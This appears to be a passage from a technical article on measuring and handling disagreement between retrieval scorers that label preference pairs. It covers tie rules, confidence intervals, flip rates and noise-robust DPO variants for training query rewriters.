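The rates leave out the ties, so they are 190 out of 880 and 176 out of 440. The intervals are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ untied pairs, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{n\hat p+\frac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}$$

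Using Wilson's interval is much like adding four imaginary pairs to the data, two of them reversed. This makes little difference with 880 pairs but can matter with 30. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) gives an example with a rate of 88% among 30 cases. The textbook formula gives an interval of 76% to nearly 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 96%. In simulations, the textbook intervals missed the true rate far too often when samples were small or rates were close to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points, and splitting a dataset by domain and margin soon produces groups that small.

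The next table sorts the untied pairs by the margin that the dense retriever gave them when it made the labels.

| Margin under the dense retriever | Web search | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest third | 105 of 300, 35.0% (29.8–40.6%) | 66 of 150, 44.0% (36.3–52.0%) |
| Middle third | 60 of 290, 20.7% (16.4–25.7%) | 58 of 145, 40.0% (32.4–48.1%) |
| Widest third | 25 of 290, 8.6% (5.9–12.4%) | 52 of 145, 35.9% (28.5–43.9%) |

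A wide margin is a good predictor of the reranker's agreement on web searches but a poor one on legal questions. This would be expected if the correlation between the two scorers' margins were about 0.78 for web searches and 0.31 for legal questions, the values that the formula for normally distributed margins gives for these overall rates. Keeping only the third of labels with the widest margins would remove most of the reversals from the web-search data, but more than a third of the remaining legal labels would still reverse under the reranker.

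### How the tie rule changes the result

Here are the same invented pairs under three tie rules for the reranker.

| Margins that count as ties | Web search | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 245 of 990 (24.7%) | 204 of 496 (41.1%) |
| Below 0.01 | 190 of 880 (21.6%) | 176 of 440 (40.0%) |
| Below 0.03 | 100 of 660 (15.2%) | 120 of 310 (38.7%) |

The web-search rate falls by more than a third as the tie rule gets stricter, because many of those reversals were near-ties. The legal rate hardly changes. A single rule would hide this difference between the domains, so results under two or three are worth reporting.

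Leaving ties out is also a choice, and it affects the disagreement rate. Li counts a pair as an agreement only if the preferred text scores strictly higher, so every tie becomes a disagreement. Under the 0.01 rule, this would make the web-search disagreement rate 310 of 1,000, or 31.0%. Counting ties as agreements would make it 19.0%. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of machine translation metrics, treats a tie as a third possible outcome for each pair. A table can do the same by giving ties their own column.

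How ties are counted can determine which scorer looks better. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested two rerankers on 2,736 queries from the NevIR benchmark. Each query comes with two passages that differ only in a detail such as a negation. A BGE reranker scored the right passage higher in 70.0% of cases. Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4, did so in 64.8%. But Qwen gave both passages the same grade in 777 cases, which the benchmark scores counted as failures. Excluding these ties and 23 cases in which Qwen returned no usable grade, Qwen was right 92% of the time and BGE still 70%.

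Some ties come from rounding. Engineers often run models in BF16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen reranker run in BF16 produced so many ties that its nDCG@10 could vary by 25.6 points (out of 100) depending on how the tied documents were ordered. The Qwen reranker's reported score of 75.0 put it just ahead of a rival at 74.5, but when averaged over all possible orderings of the ties, it scored 68.4 and the rival 74.2. The standard software had listed tied documents in dataset order, which probably placed relevant ones first.

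The remedy takes little extra compute. Yang and colleagues did only the final scoring step in a more precise format, and the gap between the best and worst orderings shrank to 1.1 points. A developer should do this before choosing a tie rule. The tie threshold then has to suit each scorer's scale. One way to set it is to score the same pairs twice with a trivial change, such as a different batch size, and treat any margin no larger than the usual difference between runs as a tie.

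When scores are based on rank, the rule for ties also has to cover missing documents. If the known passage is outside the top 100 for both rewrites of a query, the rewrites are tied, regardless of the order in which the software stores them.

### Pairs that share a query

The intervals in the example assume that every pair is independent, which is rarely true in preference datasets. With four good and six bad rewrites of one query, as in the tip-of-the-tongue search system, each good rewrite appears in six good–bad pairs. If another retriever ranks one good rewrite below all six bad ones, six labels reverse, but the developer has learned about only one rewrite.

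*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If each query contributes $m$ pairs on average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of pairs from the same query, the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 880 web-search pairs come from 110 queries and the 440 legal pairs from 55, so $m=8$ in both cases, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The denominator is then 3.1, and the effective numbers of pairs are 284 and 142. The web-search interval widens from 19.0–24.4% to 17.2–26.7%, and the legal interval from 35.5–44.6% to 32.3–48.2%. The intervals still don't overlap, so the data still support a difference between the domains. A difference half as large would be much less certain.

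Accounting for groups of related questions can triple a standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for language models on tests with grouped questions. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each question in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so it has to be calculated from the data.

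Anglin found that adjusting the number of cases is not quite enough, because the interval also needs the right degrees of freedom. With 55 queries, the multiplier is about 2.00 instead of 1.96. The alternative is a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole queries at random, with all their pairs, and recalculates the rate each time. Drawing individual pairs would again treat pairs from the same query as independent. In Anglin's simulations, also redrawing the pairs within each query worked better when groups were moderately large, but it made the intervals too wide when groups were small.

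### RAGFlip and the noise floor

Research on retriever upgrades offers the best existing model for this kind of measurement. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25 with BGE, E5 or SPLADE on three BEIR collections and tracked each query separately. A query succeeds at depth $k$ if at least one relevant passage is among the top $k$ results. Each query then has one of four outcomes, shown here for E5 on the 3,452 questions of Natural Questions at depth ten.

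| | E5 succeeds | E5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 succeeds | 1,537 (preserved) | 63 (negative flips) |
| BM25 fails | 1,422 (fixed) | 430 (unchanged failures) |

The negative-flip rate is the share of BM25's successful queries on which the new retriever fails, here 63 of 1,600, or 3.9%. At depth one, the rate ranged from 8.6% with SPLADE on HotpotQA to 37.5% with BGE on Natural Questions. The totals alone would have hidden these losses, because the new retriever succeeded on more queries than BM25 in all 45 combinations of retriever, collection and depth.

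A stricter definition of success raises the loss rate. Most HotpotQA questions need evidence from more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif required all the relevant passages to be in the top ten, rather than at least one, the rate rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%.

BGE was also more likely to lose BM25's narrow successes, at least in some collections. On FiQA, it lost 3.6% of the queries for which BM25 ranked a relevant passage first, but 20.0% of those for which BM25 ranked the first relevant passage between sixth and tenth. On Natural Questions, the loss rate did not rise steadily as BM25's rank for the first relevant passage worsened. This is a good reason to break reversal rates down by margin rather than assume that wide margins are always safer.

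To compare BGE and E5 as replacements for BM25 on the same queries, Irankhah and Arif used McNemar's test, which counts only the queries on which the two differ. On Natural Questions at depth ten, BGE alone lost 60 of BM25's successes and E5 alone lost 26. If the two were equally prone to losses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. On FiQA the direction reversed, with BGE alone losing 10 and E5 alone losing 20. That difference could easily be chance at depth ten, but the difference was significant at depths of 20 and 50. E5 may have done better on Natural Questions because its training data included that dataset.

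The same test works for reversals. A developer comparing two possible replacement scorers can count the pairs that only one of them reverses. The test can't compare web-search pairs with legal pairs, because it only works when both sets of results come from the same pairs. If many pairs share a query, the developer needs a query-level bootstrap instead.

Irankhah and Arif also measured a noise floor, the number of losses that a small change to BM25 causes. Changing $k_1$ from 1.5 to 1.2 lost 20 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions at depth ten, and changing $b$ from 0.75 to 0.65 lost 23. The new retrievers lost between 63 and 97, so the reshuffling that any adjustment produces can't explain most of their losses. The floor can be higher relative to a retriever's losses. On FiQA at depth 20, the change to $b$ lost 7 successes and BGE lost 16. The floor also isn't pure noise. The new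 value of $b$ fixed 100 queries on Natural Questions at depth ten, so it was a better setting for that collection.

To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the new scorer, a developer can relabel the same sample of preference pairs with the original scorer under slightly different settings. Suppose a dense retriever reverses 22% of BM25's labels. If a small change to $b$, BM25's length-normalization parameter, reverses 4%, the new retriever accounts for most of the disagreement. If that change reverses 18%, many of the pairs are near-ties, and the developer should examine the labels before the retriever.

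RAGFlip counts lost queries, not reversed pairs, and either can occur without the other. Suppose BM25 ranks a relevant document 2nd and an irrelevant one 4th, and another retriever swaps them. The pair reverses, but RAGFlip records the query as preserved at depth ten. Now suppose the query has only one relevant document, which drops from 9th to 12th, while an irrelevant one drops from 30th to 60th. The query is lost at depth ten, but the pair keeps its order.

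### Deciding which scorer is right

A reversal may come from an error by one scorer, a near-tie, or a real difference between two search systems. The noise floor and the tie rule identify most near-ties. Reversals over query rewrites often reflect real differences, as in the laptop example. Reversals over documents need outside evidence to settle.

Where gold labels exist, they are the easiest evidence to use. On a reversed pair with a gold label, exactly one of the two scorers is right, so McNemar's test applies directly. Suppose 90 of the 176 legal reversals have gold labels, each from a different query, and the reranker is right on 60 of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times, so the original labels are probably less accurate than the reranker's in this domain. A split of 47 to 43 would suggest that neither scorer is reliable on the disputed pairs.

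Gold labels also have gaps and errors. Irankhah and Arif point out that BEIR's judgements are incomplete, and an unjudged passage counts as irrelevant even if it answers the question. In a human review of 76 NevIR queries by Bian and colleagues, the reviewers saw no difference between the passages in 19 queries, although the benchmark ranks them, and four cases remained unresolved. Of the 52 clear preferences that they could compare with the benchmark, 47 matched its label and five, about a tenth, contradicted it.

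A reader's answers are another test. Irankhah and Arif gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the top ten passages from BM25 and then from the new retriever, for HotpotQA questions on which the new retriever had lost the relevant passage. The model's answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of these cases. (In control samples where both retrievers had succeeded, the share was 1% to 7%.)

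The other losses weren't necessarily harmless. In about four fifths of the cases, the model had already answered incorrectly with BM25's passages, so the change couldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Of the 79 cases in which it had answered correctly, it got 76 wrong after the change. A stronger reader could settle more disputes, but its results may not hold for other readers. In Zhou's experiments, readers often disagreed about whether a document helped.

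Human review costs the most, so developers will usually want to use it only for disputed pairs. Reviewers should see the two candidates in random order, without the scores, and be able to answer that neither is better. The pairs they review also need to be a random sample of the disputed ones. Bian and colleagues had one annotator, with help from a model, review 122 cases selected because of errors, and the annotator questioned the official label in 55 of them. They note that cases selected this way can't show how often the labels are wrong in general.

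### Shared errors

Reviewing only the pairs on which two scorers disagree misses the pairs that both got wrong. Each pair has only one wrong choice, so two scorers that are both wrong agree.

Suppose two scorers are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% and both are right on 64%. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they instead share training data and are both wrong on 12%, both are right on 72%, so they agree on 84%. The reversal rate halves from 32% to 16%, but only 86% of the agreed labels are correct. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the scorers are too similar to check each other.

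Fayyaz and colleagues tested eight retrievers, including Contriever and Dragon+, on pairs made up of a short document without the answer and a document with it. None preferred the document with the answer in more than 8.0% of pairs. Even if no two were ever right about the same pair, all eight were wrong on at least 78% of pairs, so adding more retrievers to the vote would not have helped. Several had been trained on MS MARCO, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original Contriever had not and did no better. The test deliberately combined several known weaknesses, so retrievers will do much better on ordinary pairs.

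Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the short document in each pair, and retrievers still preferred it to the document with the correct answer every time. GPT-4o and its smaller version then answered less accurately with the false document than with no document, which exposed the retrievers' error. A sample of the pairs on which scorers agree should therefore go through the same checks as the disputed pairs.

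Language models used as scorers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

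In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models tested answered six of 46 difficult science questions incorrectly. It concludes that agreement between model families is not itself evidence of correctness. This is slightly overstated, because agreement raises the chance that a label is correct from 80% to 86% in the example above, even with shared errors. But that gain is small, and a developer who assumed independent errors would expect 94%.

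### A preferred passage can still rank low

A sign count also ignores how high the two passages rank, so a scorer that puts the right passage 100th and the wrong one 101st passes the test on that pair. This mattered a great deal in an experiment by Bian and colleagues. For each NevIR query, they collected candidate passages from a dense retriever, a learned sparse retriever and BM25, and ranked them by a weighted sum of the three scores. They then trained another ranker only on the two passages in each NevIR pair and used it to reorder all the candidates.

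| Ranking method | Right passage above the wrong one | Mean reciprocal rank of the right passage | Its mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three scores | 52.30% | 0.58 | 4.0 |
| Ranker trained on the pairs alone | 56.62% | 0.31 | 92.3 |
| Ranker trained on pairs and other candidates | 54.53% | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Weighted sum, with Qwen regrading the top 20 | 77.45% | 0.75 | 3.1 |

The ranker trained on the pairs alone ordered more of them correctly than the weighted sum did, but it dropped the right passage from about 4th place to 92nd on average. Both passages in a pair reached the top ten for 2,547 queries under the weighted sum and for only 64 under this ranker. Its training never compared the pair with any other candidate, so it wasn't rewarded for keeping either passage near the top.

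Adding eight other candidates per query to the training data and marking them as worse than both passages moved the right passage back up the ranking, but erased about half of the improvement in pair order. Bian and colleagues changed the labels and their weights at the same time, so the added passages may not explain all of the recovery. They also had no human judgements for the added passages, some of which may have been relevant.

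Regrading the top 20 with Qwen improved both pair order and list position, so the two don't have to conflict. But breaking Qwen's ties with the pair-trained ranker instead of the weighted sum raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 78.47% and lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.75 to 0.71. A reversal count should therefore be reported with the chosen document's rank under each scorer, at least when the labels will train a search system.

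## Training on pairs that scorers dispute

When labels reverse under another retriever, the simplest response is to relabel the pairs with the retriever that the finished system will use. That isn't possible if the team hasn't chosen one yet, or if it inherited the pairs without what it needs to rescore them. The team can still drop doubtful pairs, combine several scorers' labels, give the model each label's scorer as an input, or change the training loss so that wrong labels affect the model less.

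### Dropping pairs with narrow margins

A margin threshold needs only the scores that produced the labels. Li and Zhou (2026) tested several thresholds in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*. DeepSeek-V3.1, a 685-billion-parameter model, wrote two answer-like passages for each of 8,000 web-search queries, one when given four examples and one when given none. BM25 then searched with the query plus each passage. The two passages became a preference pair if their nDCG@10 scores differed by at least the threshold. Li and Zhou first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate DeepSeek's passages, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

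Li and Zhou tested thresholds of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with BM25 on the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC web-search task. The best threshold was 0.01, with an nDCG@10 of 0.654, but all four scored above 0.65. A difference of less than 0.004 over 43 queries could easily be chance. Li and Zhou attribute the slightly lower results at 0.05 and 0.1 to having fewer pairs left. Because they used BM25 for both the labels and the test, the results don't show whether a stricter threshold would help with another retriever.

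They also tested the trained model with BGE, at the 0.01 threshold. The table gives nDCG@10 for the 2019 task and its 2020 successor.

| Source of the added passage | BM25, 2019 | BGE, 2019 | BM25, 2020 | BGE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.506 | 0.702 | 0.480 | 0.677 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.616 | 0.668 | 0.548 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3 after imitation | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3 after DPO alone | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.585 | 0.683 |
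| Qwen3 after imitation and DPO | 0.654 | 0.723 | 0.592 | 0.706 |

The full method's gain on the 2019 task shrinks from 14.8 points out of 100 with BM25 to 2.1 with BGE. With DPO alone, the BGE score is 0.689, which is lower than for the plain queries, so the gain becomes a loss. DPO did improve on the untrained model's passages under BGE, but adding a passage at all lowered the score by more than DPO raised it.

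Li and Zhou don't say whether they relabelled the pairs with BGE for this test. If they kept BM25's labels, the labels transferred well. After imitation, DPO added 1.3 points with BM25 and 2.2 with BGE in 2019, and 1.2 and 0.8 in 2020. But none of these four gains was statistically significant.

Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a margin threshold helps little if the searches will use a different retriever whose scores are only weakly correlated with the first one's. At a correlation of 0.2, keeping only margins wider than one standard deviation would discard 68% of the pairs but lower the reversal rate only from 44% to 38%.

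### Keeping only pairs that judges agree on

A second scorer can reveal disagreements that the first scorer's margin doesn't show. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, used language models as judges to filter shopping data by agreement. They asked Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro which of two products that a commercial search engine had ranked next to each other suited the query better. Each judge saw the products in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same product both times. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least one judge made a consistent choice and no other judge consistently chose the other product.

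The filter kept 10,511 of 23,000 pairs. It removed 12,350 ties, where no judge made a consistent choice, and 139 pairs on which judges conflicted. Those conflicts were about 2% of the 6,427 pairs on which at least two judges made a choice. Two retrievers could easily conflict more often, because these judges all followed the same written procedure, in which checking hard constraints such as a stated budget came first.

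The surviving pairs fall into three tiers. All three judges chose the same product in 1,843 pairs, two did in 4,445, and a single judge decided the other 4,223. Every system that Xue and colleagues tested scored 20 to 26 points lower on the single-judge tier than on the unanimous one. The single-judge pairs may be harder, or more of their labels may be wrong, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

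The tiers also depend on how often each judge voted. Gemma voted on 93% of the surviving pairs, DeepSeek on 66% and Qwen on only 19%. A unanimous label, the strongest, requires Qwen's vote, and about 94% of the surviving pairs Qwen voted on are in the unanimous tier. Whether a pair got that label therefore depended largely on whether Qwen voted on it.

For training, Xue and colleagues used a separate set of about 4,400 pairs. A pair qualified only if Qwen and Gemma chose the same product in both orders. This rule would have kept at most 8.5% of the benchmark's candidate pairs, because Qwen made a choice on only that share of them.

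Such a filter changes the mix of training data. In the invented example from the last section, the two scorers agreed on 690 of 1,000 web-search pairs and 264 of 500 legal pairs. Keeping only those would cut the legal share of the data from 33% to 28%, even though the original scorer needs the most correction on legal questions. The filter also keeps any errors that the scorers share. If the developer filters the test set the same way, a model trained on the filtered data may look better than it is.

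Some hard pairs, however, add little useful training signal. Xue and colleagues looked for pairs that their current reranker scored almost equally and sent them to the judges. The first round raised accuracy on easy development pairs from 0.836 to 0.844. In later rounds, the share of pairs with a clean, agreed label fell from 26% to 6% because the judges called more of them ties.

Some pairs on which judges tie still have a right answer, though. When a shopper states a budget, software can check the price against it. Xue and colleagues trained a small reranker on labels from this check, and it chose correctly in 94.7% of budget tests. The tests included pairs where both products were affordable and the more expensive one was better, so always picking the cheaper product would have failed. Training on the judges' general preferences had only pushed models towards cheaper products. A check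 of this kind is worth looking for before discarding a whole group of disputed pairs.

### Combining the scorers' labels

A developer can keep the disputed pairs by merging the scores into one label, but the label depends on the formula. In the laptop example, the two retrievers ranked the right page 2nd and 5th for rewrite A, and 10th and 1st for rewrite B. Averaging the reciprocal ranks gives A 0.35 and B 0.55, so B wins. Reciprocal rank fusion usually adds 60 to each rank before taking the reciprocal, which makes first place worth only slightly more than fifth. The sums are then 0.0315 for A and 0.0307 for B, so A wins.

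If the finished system will itself fuse two retrievers, its own formula is the right one for the labels. Otherwise a fused label is a compromise, and it may suit neither retriever very well. (Ensembles of reward models, which average several models' scores for an answer, involve the same kind of compromise.)

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search*, used three kinds of feedback without merging them into one label. A language model wrote several rewrites of each question in a conversation, and each rewrite received three scores:

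- The rewriting score measures how close its meaning is to that of the other rewrites, with a bonus for length.
- The retrieval score counts how many of its top 100 BM25 results also appear in the other rewrites' results, on average.
- The response score compares the answer that a language model gives to it with the answers to the other rewrites.

None of these needs a known passage or answer, so the method is easy to apply to new conversations. It also means the labels favor the most typical rewrite. If most of the rewrites misread the question, a correct one is likely to be the rejected candidate.

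The scores often ranked rewrites differently. On TopiOCQA, the rankings by rewriting score and by retrieval score had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.36, so about 32% of pairs were in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Cao and colleagues therefore made a preference pair for each score from the rewrites it ranked best and worst, and put a tag naming the score in the prompt. The trained model writes one query for each tag, and the search uses the three queries joined.

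Training with the tags and joining the resulting queries gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.414 with ANCE on TopiOCQA. Training without the tags gave 0.392, probably because the same rewrite could then be chosen in one pair and rejected in another for the same prompt. Queries written for a single tag scored between 0.373 and 0.381, but part of that gap may come from the extra text in the joined query. The retrieval tag alone scored lowest, which Cao and colleagues attribute to irrelevant material in the retrieved passages. Another possible reason is that those labels came from BM25, while the test used ANCE.

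Joining the queries can improve a search or make it worse. For a question about what happened to the outlaw Ned Kelly in a shoemaker's shop, none of the three queries ranked the right passage in the top 100, while the joined query ranked it 19th. But for 9.6% of the questions on which the joined query failed, one of the single queries would have succeeded. Cao and colleagues also searched with each query separately and fused the three lists of results, which scored 0.409, slightly lower than joining the queries.

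Their comparison includes AdaCQR (2025), a rewriter aligned with both sparse and dense retrieval. On TopiOCQA, AdaCQR and RetPO both score 0.283 with BM25, but AdaCQR scores higher with ANCE, at 0.385 to RetPO's 0.300. This result is consistent with a benefit from combined labels, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

### Telling the model which retriever it serves

Tags can also name the retriever. The same text can then be the chosen rewrite for BM25 and the rejected one for a dense retriever without contradiction, because the prompts differ. In *Retriever-Aware Query Rewriting for Tip-Of-The-Tongue Search via Preference Optimization*, Faria and Santos built a rewriter of this kind for BM25, SPLADE and Harrier, a dense retriever built from a language model. The prompt names the retriever and describes a good query for it, such as one that relies heavily on keywords for a lexical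 retriever.

The rewriter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first imitates rewrites that a larger model wrote for each retriever. It then writes five new rewrites per query and retriever, and each receives the reward

$$R=0.1\,\big(\ln p_{\text{gold}}-\ln \bar p_{\text{neg}}\big)+\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}+2)}$$

The rank is the position of the known right document, counting from 0, so first place adds 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The bracket measures how far the retriever's score for that document stands out from the rest. To compute it, Faria and Santos standardise the scores of the retrieved documents and apply a softmax, as in AdaQR. The right document's share of the total is $p_{\text{gold}}$, and the average share of the others is $\bar p_{\text{neg}}$. If the search does not retrieve the document, the last term is 0 and the bracket is set to −10, so the total reward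 is −1.

The rewrites with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair, unless they tie. Training uses SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. Each retriever labels its own rewrites, so scores never have to be compared across retrievers.

One setting differs between the three retrievers. Faria and Santos divide SPLADE's scores by 10 inside the softmax because its raw scores are large. But standardising has already removed the scale, so the division mainly shrinks the bracket to about a tenth of its size. SPLADE's labels therefore depend more on rank than the other two retrievers' labels do.

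The table gives the share of 622 test queries for which the right document reached the top 1,000 results.

| Stage | BM25 | SPLADE | Harrier | All three fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 0.486 | 0.653 | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Untrained rewriter | 0.590 | 0.662 | 0.752 | 0.788 |
| Rewriter after imitation | 0.617 | 0.715 | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| Retrievers tuned as well | 0.605 | 0.749 | 0.825 | 0.842 |
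| Rewriter after preference training | 0.682 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.855 |

Preference training improved all three retrievers by 4.5 to 7.7 points, and each gain was statistically significant. After training, Harrier alone did better than the fused ranking, so combining it with the two weaker retrievers made the results worse.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from naming the retriever, because Faria and Santos ran no version without the names and didn't try queries written for one retriever on another. The closest evidence is the tag test by Cao and colleagues, but those tags named kinds of feedback rather than retrievers. The method also needs new rewrites and labels for each retriever, and it has no tag for a retriever added to the system later. Faria and Santos leave testing on a new retriever to future work.

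### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The last group of remedies leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed the standard correction for labels that flip at a known rate $e$. With $L(a,b)$ as the DPO loss when $a$ is the chosen text and $b$ the rejected one, the corrected loss is

$$L_e=\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})-e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e}$$

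To see why it works, let $L_+$ be the loss with the true label and $L_-$ the loss with the opposite label. The recorded label is right with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_+-eL_-\big]+e\big[(1-e)L_--eL_+\big]}{1-2e}=\frac{(1-2e)\,L_+}{1-2e}=L_+$$

The terms with $L_-$ cancel, and on average the model trains as if every label were right.

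This method becomes less reliable as the flip rate $e$ rises. At $e=0.1$, the two losses have weights of 1.125 and −0.125. At $e=0.4$, the weights are 3 and −2, so each pair has a large effect and the result depends heavily on which labels flipped. The formula divides by zero at $e=0.5$, where labels are wrong half the time and so carry no information.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded preference. Ordinary DPO gives a pair a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to this weight, or 2 at $e=0.4$, so the weight never falls to zero. Wrong labels get the extra weight too. The method therefore relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs, and it works less well if the model memorises individual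 pairs. A simpler loss called cDPO subtracts $e$ from the ordinary DPO weight instead, so the weight falls to zero when $p$ reaches $1-e$.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a flip. In the last section's example, two scorers were each wrong on 20% of pairs and disagreed on 32%. A developer who wants to match the second scorer should set $e$ to 0.32, which is the reversal rate. One who wants to recover the true preferences should set $e$ to 0.20, which the reversal rate does not give.

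### Flip rates that depend on the text

Reversals between retrievers aren't spread evenly, so a single rate is wrong for most groups of pairs. Suppose the reversal rate is 10% in half the data and 40% in the other half, and the developer uses the average, 0.25. If $\rho$ is a group's actual rate, the corrected loss for that group averages

$$\frac{(1-\rho-e)\,L_++(\rho-e)\,L_-}{1-2e}$$

The first half trains with weights of 1.3 on the right direction and −0.3 on the wrong one, which is an overcorrection. The second half trains with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the wrong direction still has some influence. In a group where 70% of labels reverse, as can happen when every pair compares keywords with a full question, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the model learns mostly the wrong preference.

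FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair. The estimate comes from a logistic regression on the lengths of the two texts, how probable the model finds them, and the model's own margin between them. The loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

The bracket is the probability of seeing the recorded label, either because it is the true label or because the true label was flipped. When $p=0.5$, ordinary DPO gives the update a weight of 0.5. FA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.4 if $\varepsilon=0.1$, zero if $\varepsilon=0.5$, and −0.3 if $\varepsilon=0.8$. The negative weight means the update goes against the recorded label.

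To test this, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features of the texts instead of at random. They measured how often the trained model preferred the right text in clean test pairs. The table shows the percentages for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two preference datasets.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Constant-rate correction | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
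| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH Golden | 0% | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH Golden | 20% | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

The constant-rate correction helps at 20% but does worse than plain DPO at 40%, while FA-DPO barely loses accuracy. This comparison favours FA-DPO because a logistic formula much like its own produced the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. However, replacing "transfer" with "rollover" could reverse a label without changing the length of the text.

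A team that has rescored a sample of its pairs could train the flip model on the reversals it found, using features suited to the two retrievers. FA-DPO must infer the flips from the training labels alone, so it can misclassify a real preference for short texts as a flipping pattern, or the reverse.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither text is really better. The method takes the DPO margin of the model in training, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is right, a low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. With equal starting weights for the three possibilities and all temperatures set to 1, a pair two standard deviations below average gets a flip weight of 0.96. The loss uses the three weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed,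 and a term that discourages any large margin. Training begins with plain DPO, and the loss for uncertain pairs stays close to it throughout.

Cho and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with those of ordinary DPO models in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, ahead of 55.5% for the next-best method, though its worst result was 41.2%. When they removed the option to reverse labels, the average over four benchmarks for one small model fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the tie option instead lowered the average to 57.6%.

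The method is less good at identifying individual flips. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. With only 5% of labels deliberately flipped, the average flip weight was 0.265. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the running average may also have raised this figure, because a pair with a positive margin can fall below the running average and PLC-DPO can then treat it as flipped.

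Labels that reverse under another retriever are harder to handle, because PLC-DPO uses the model being trained to detect flips. The main noise test by Cho and colleagues flipped labels at random, and a random flip contradicts what the model learns from similar pairs. If BM25 consistently gives higher scores to rewrites that repeat exact terms, the model will learn that pattern during the opening stage. It will then treat BM25's labels as right and the exceptions as suspect. PLC-DPO can correct a scorer's occasional mistakes, but it cannot detect that another retriever would rank the rewrites differently.

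### Known and unknown retrievers

When the retriever is known, the best remedy is to relabel the pairs with it and use a low margin threshold to remove ties. Reversals under other retrievers then don't matter, and relabelling usually takes one search per candidate. In *Suit the Remedy to the Retriever*, Meng, Wang and colleagues show that matching the retriever can help in image search. Their system sends a query to the image retriever CLIP, then a language model that can read images compares the wrong pictures with the right one and rewords the query. For example, it changes "snarling" dogs to dogs "showing their teeth". A smaller rewriter is then trained on these examples and on rankings of alternative rewrites.

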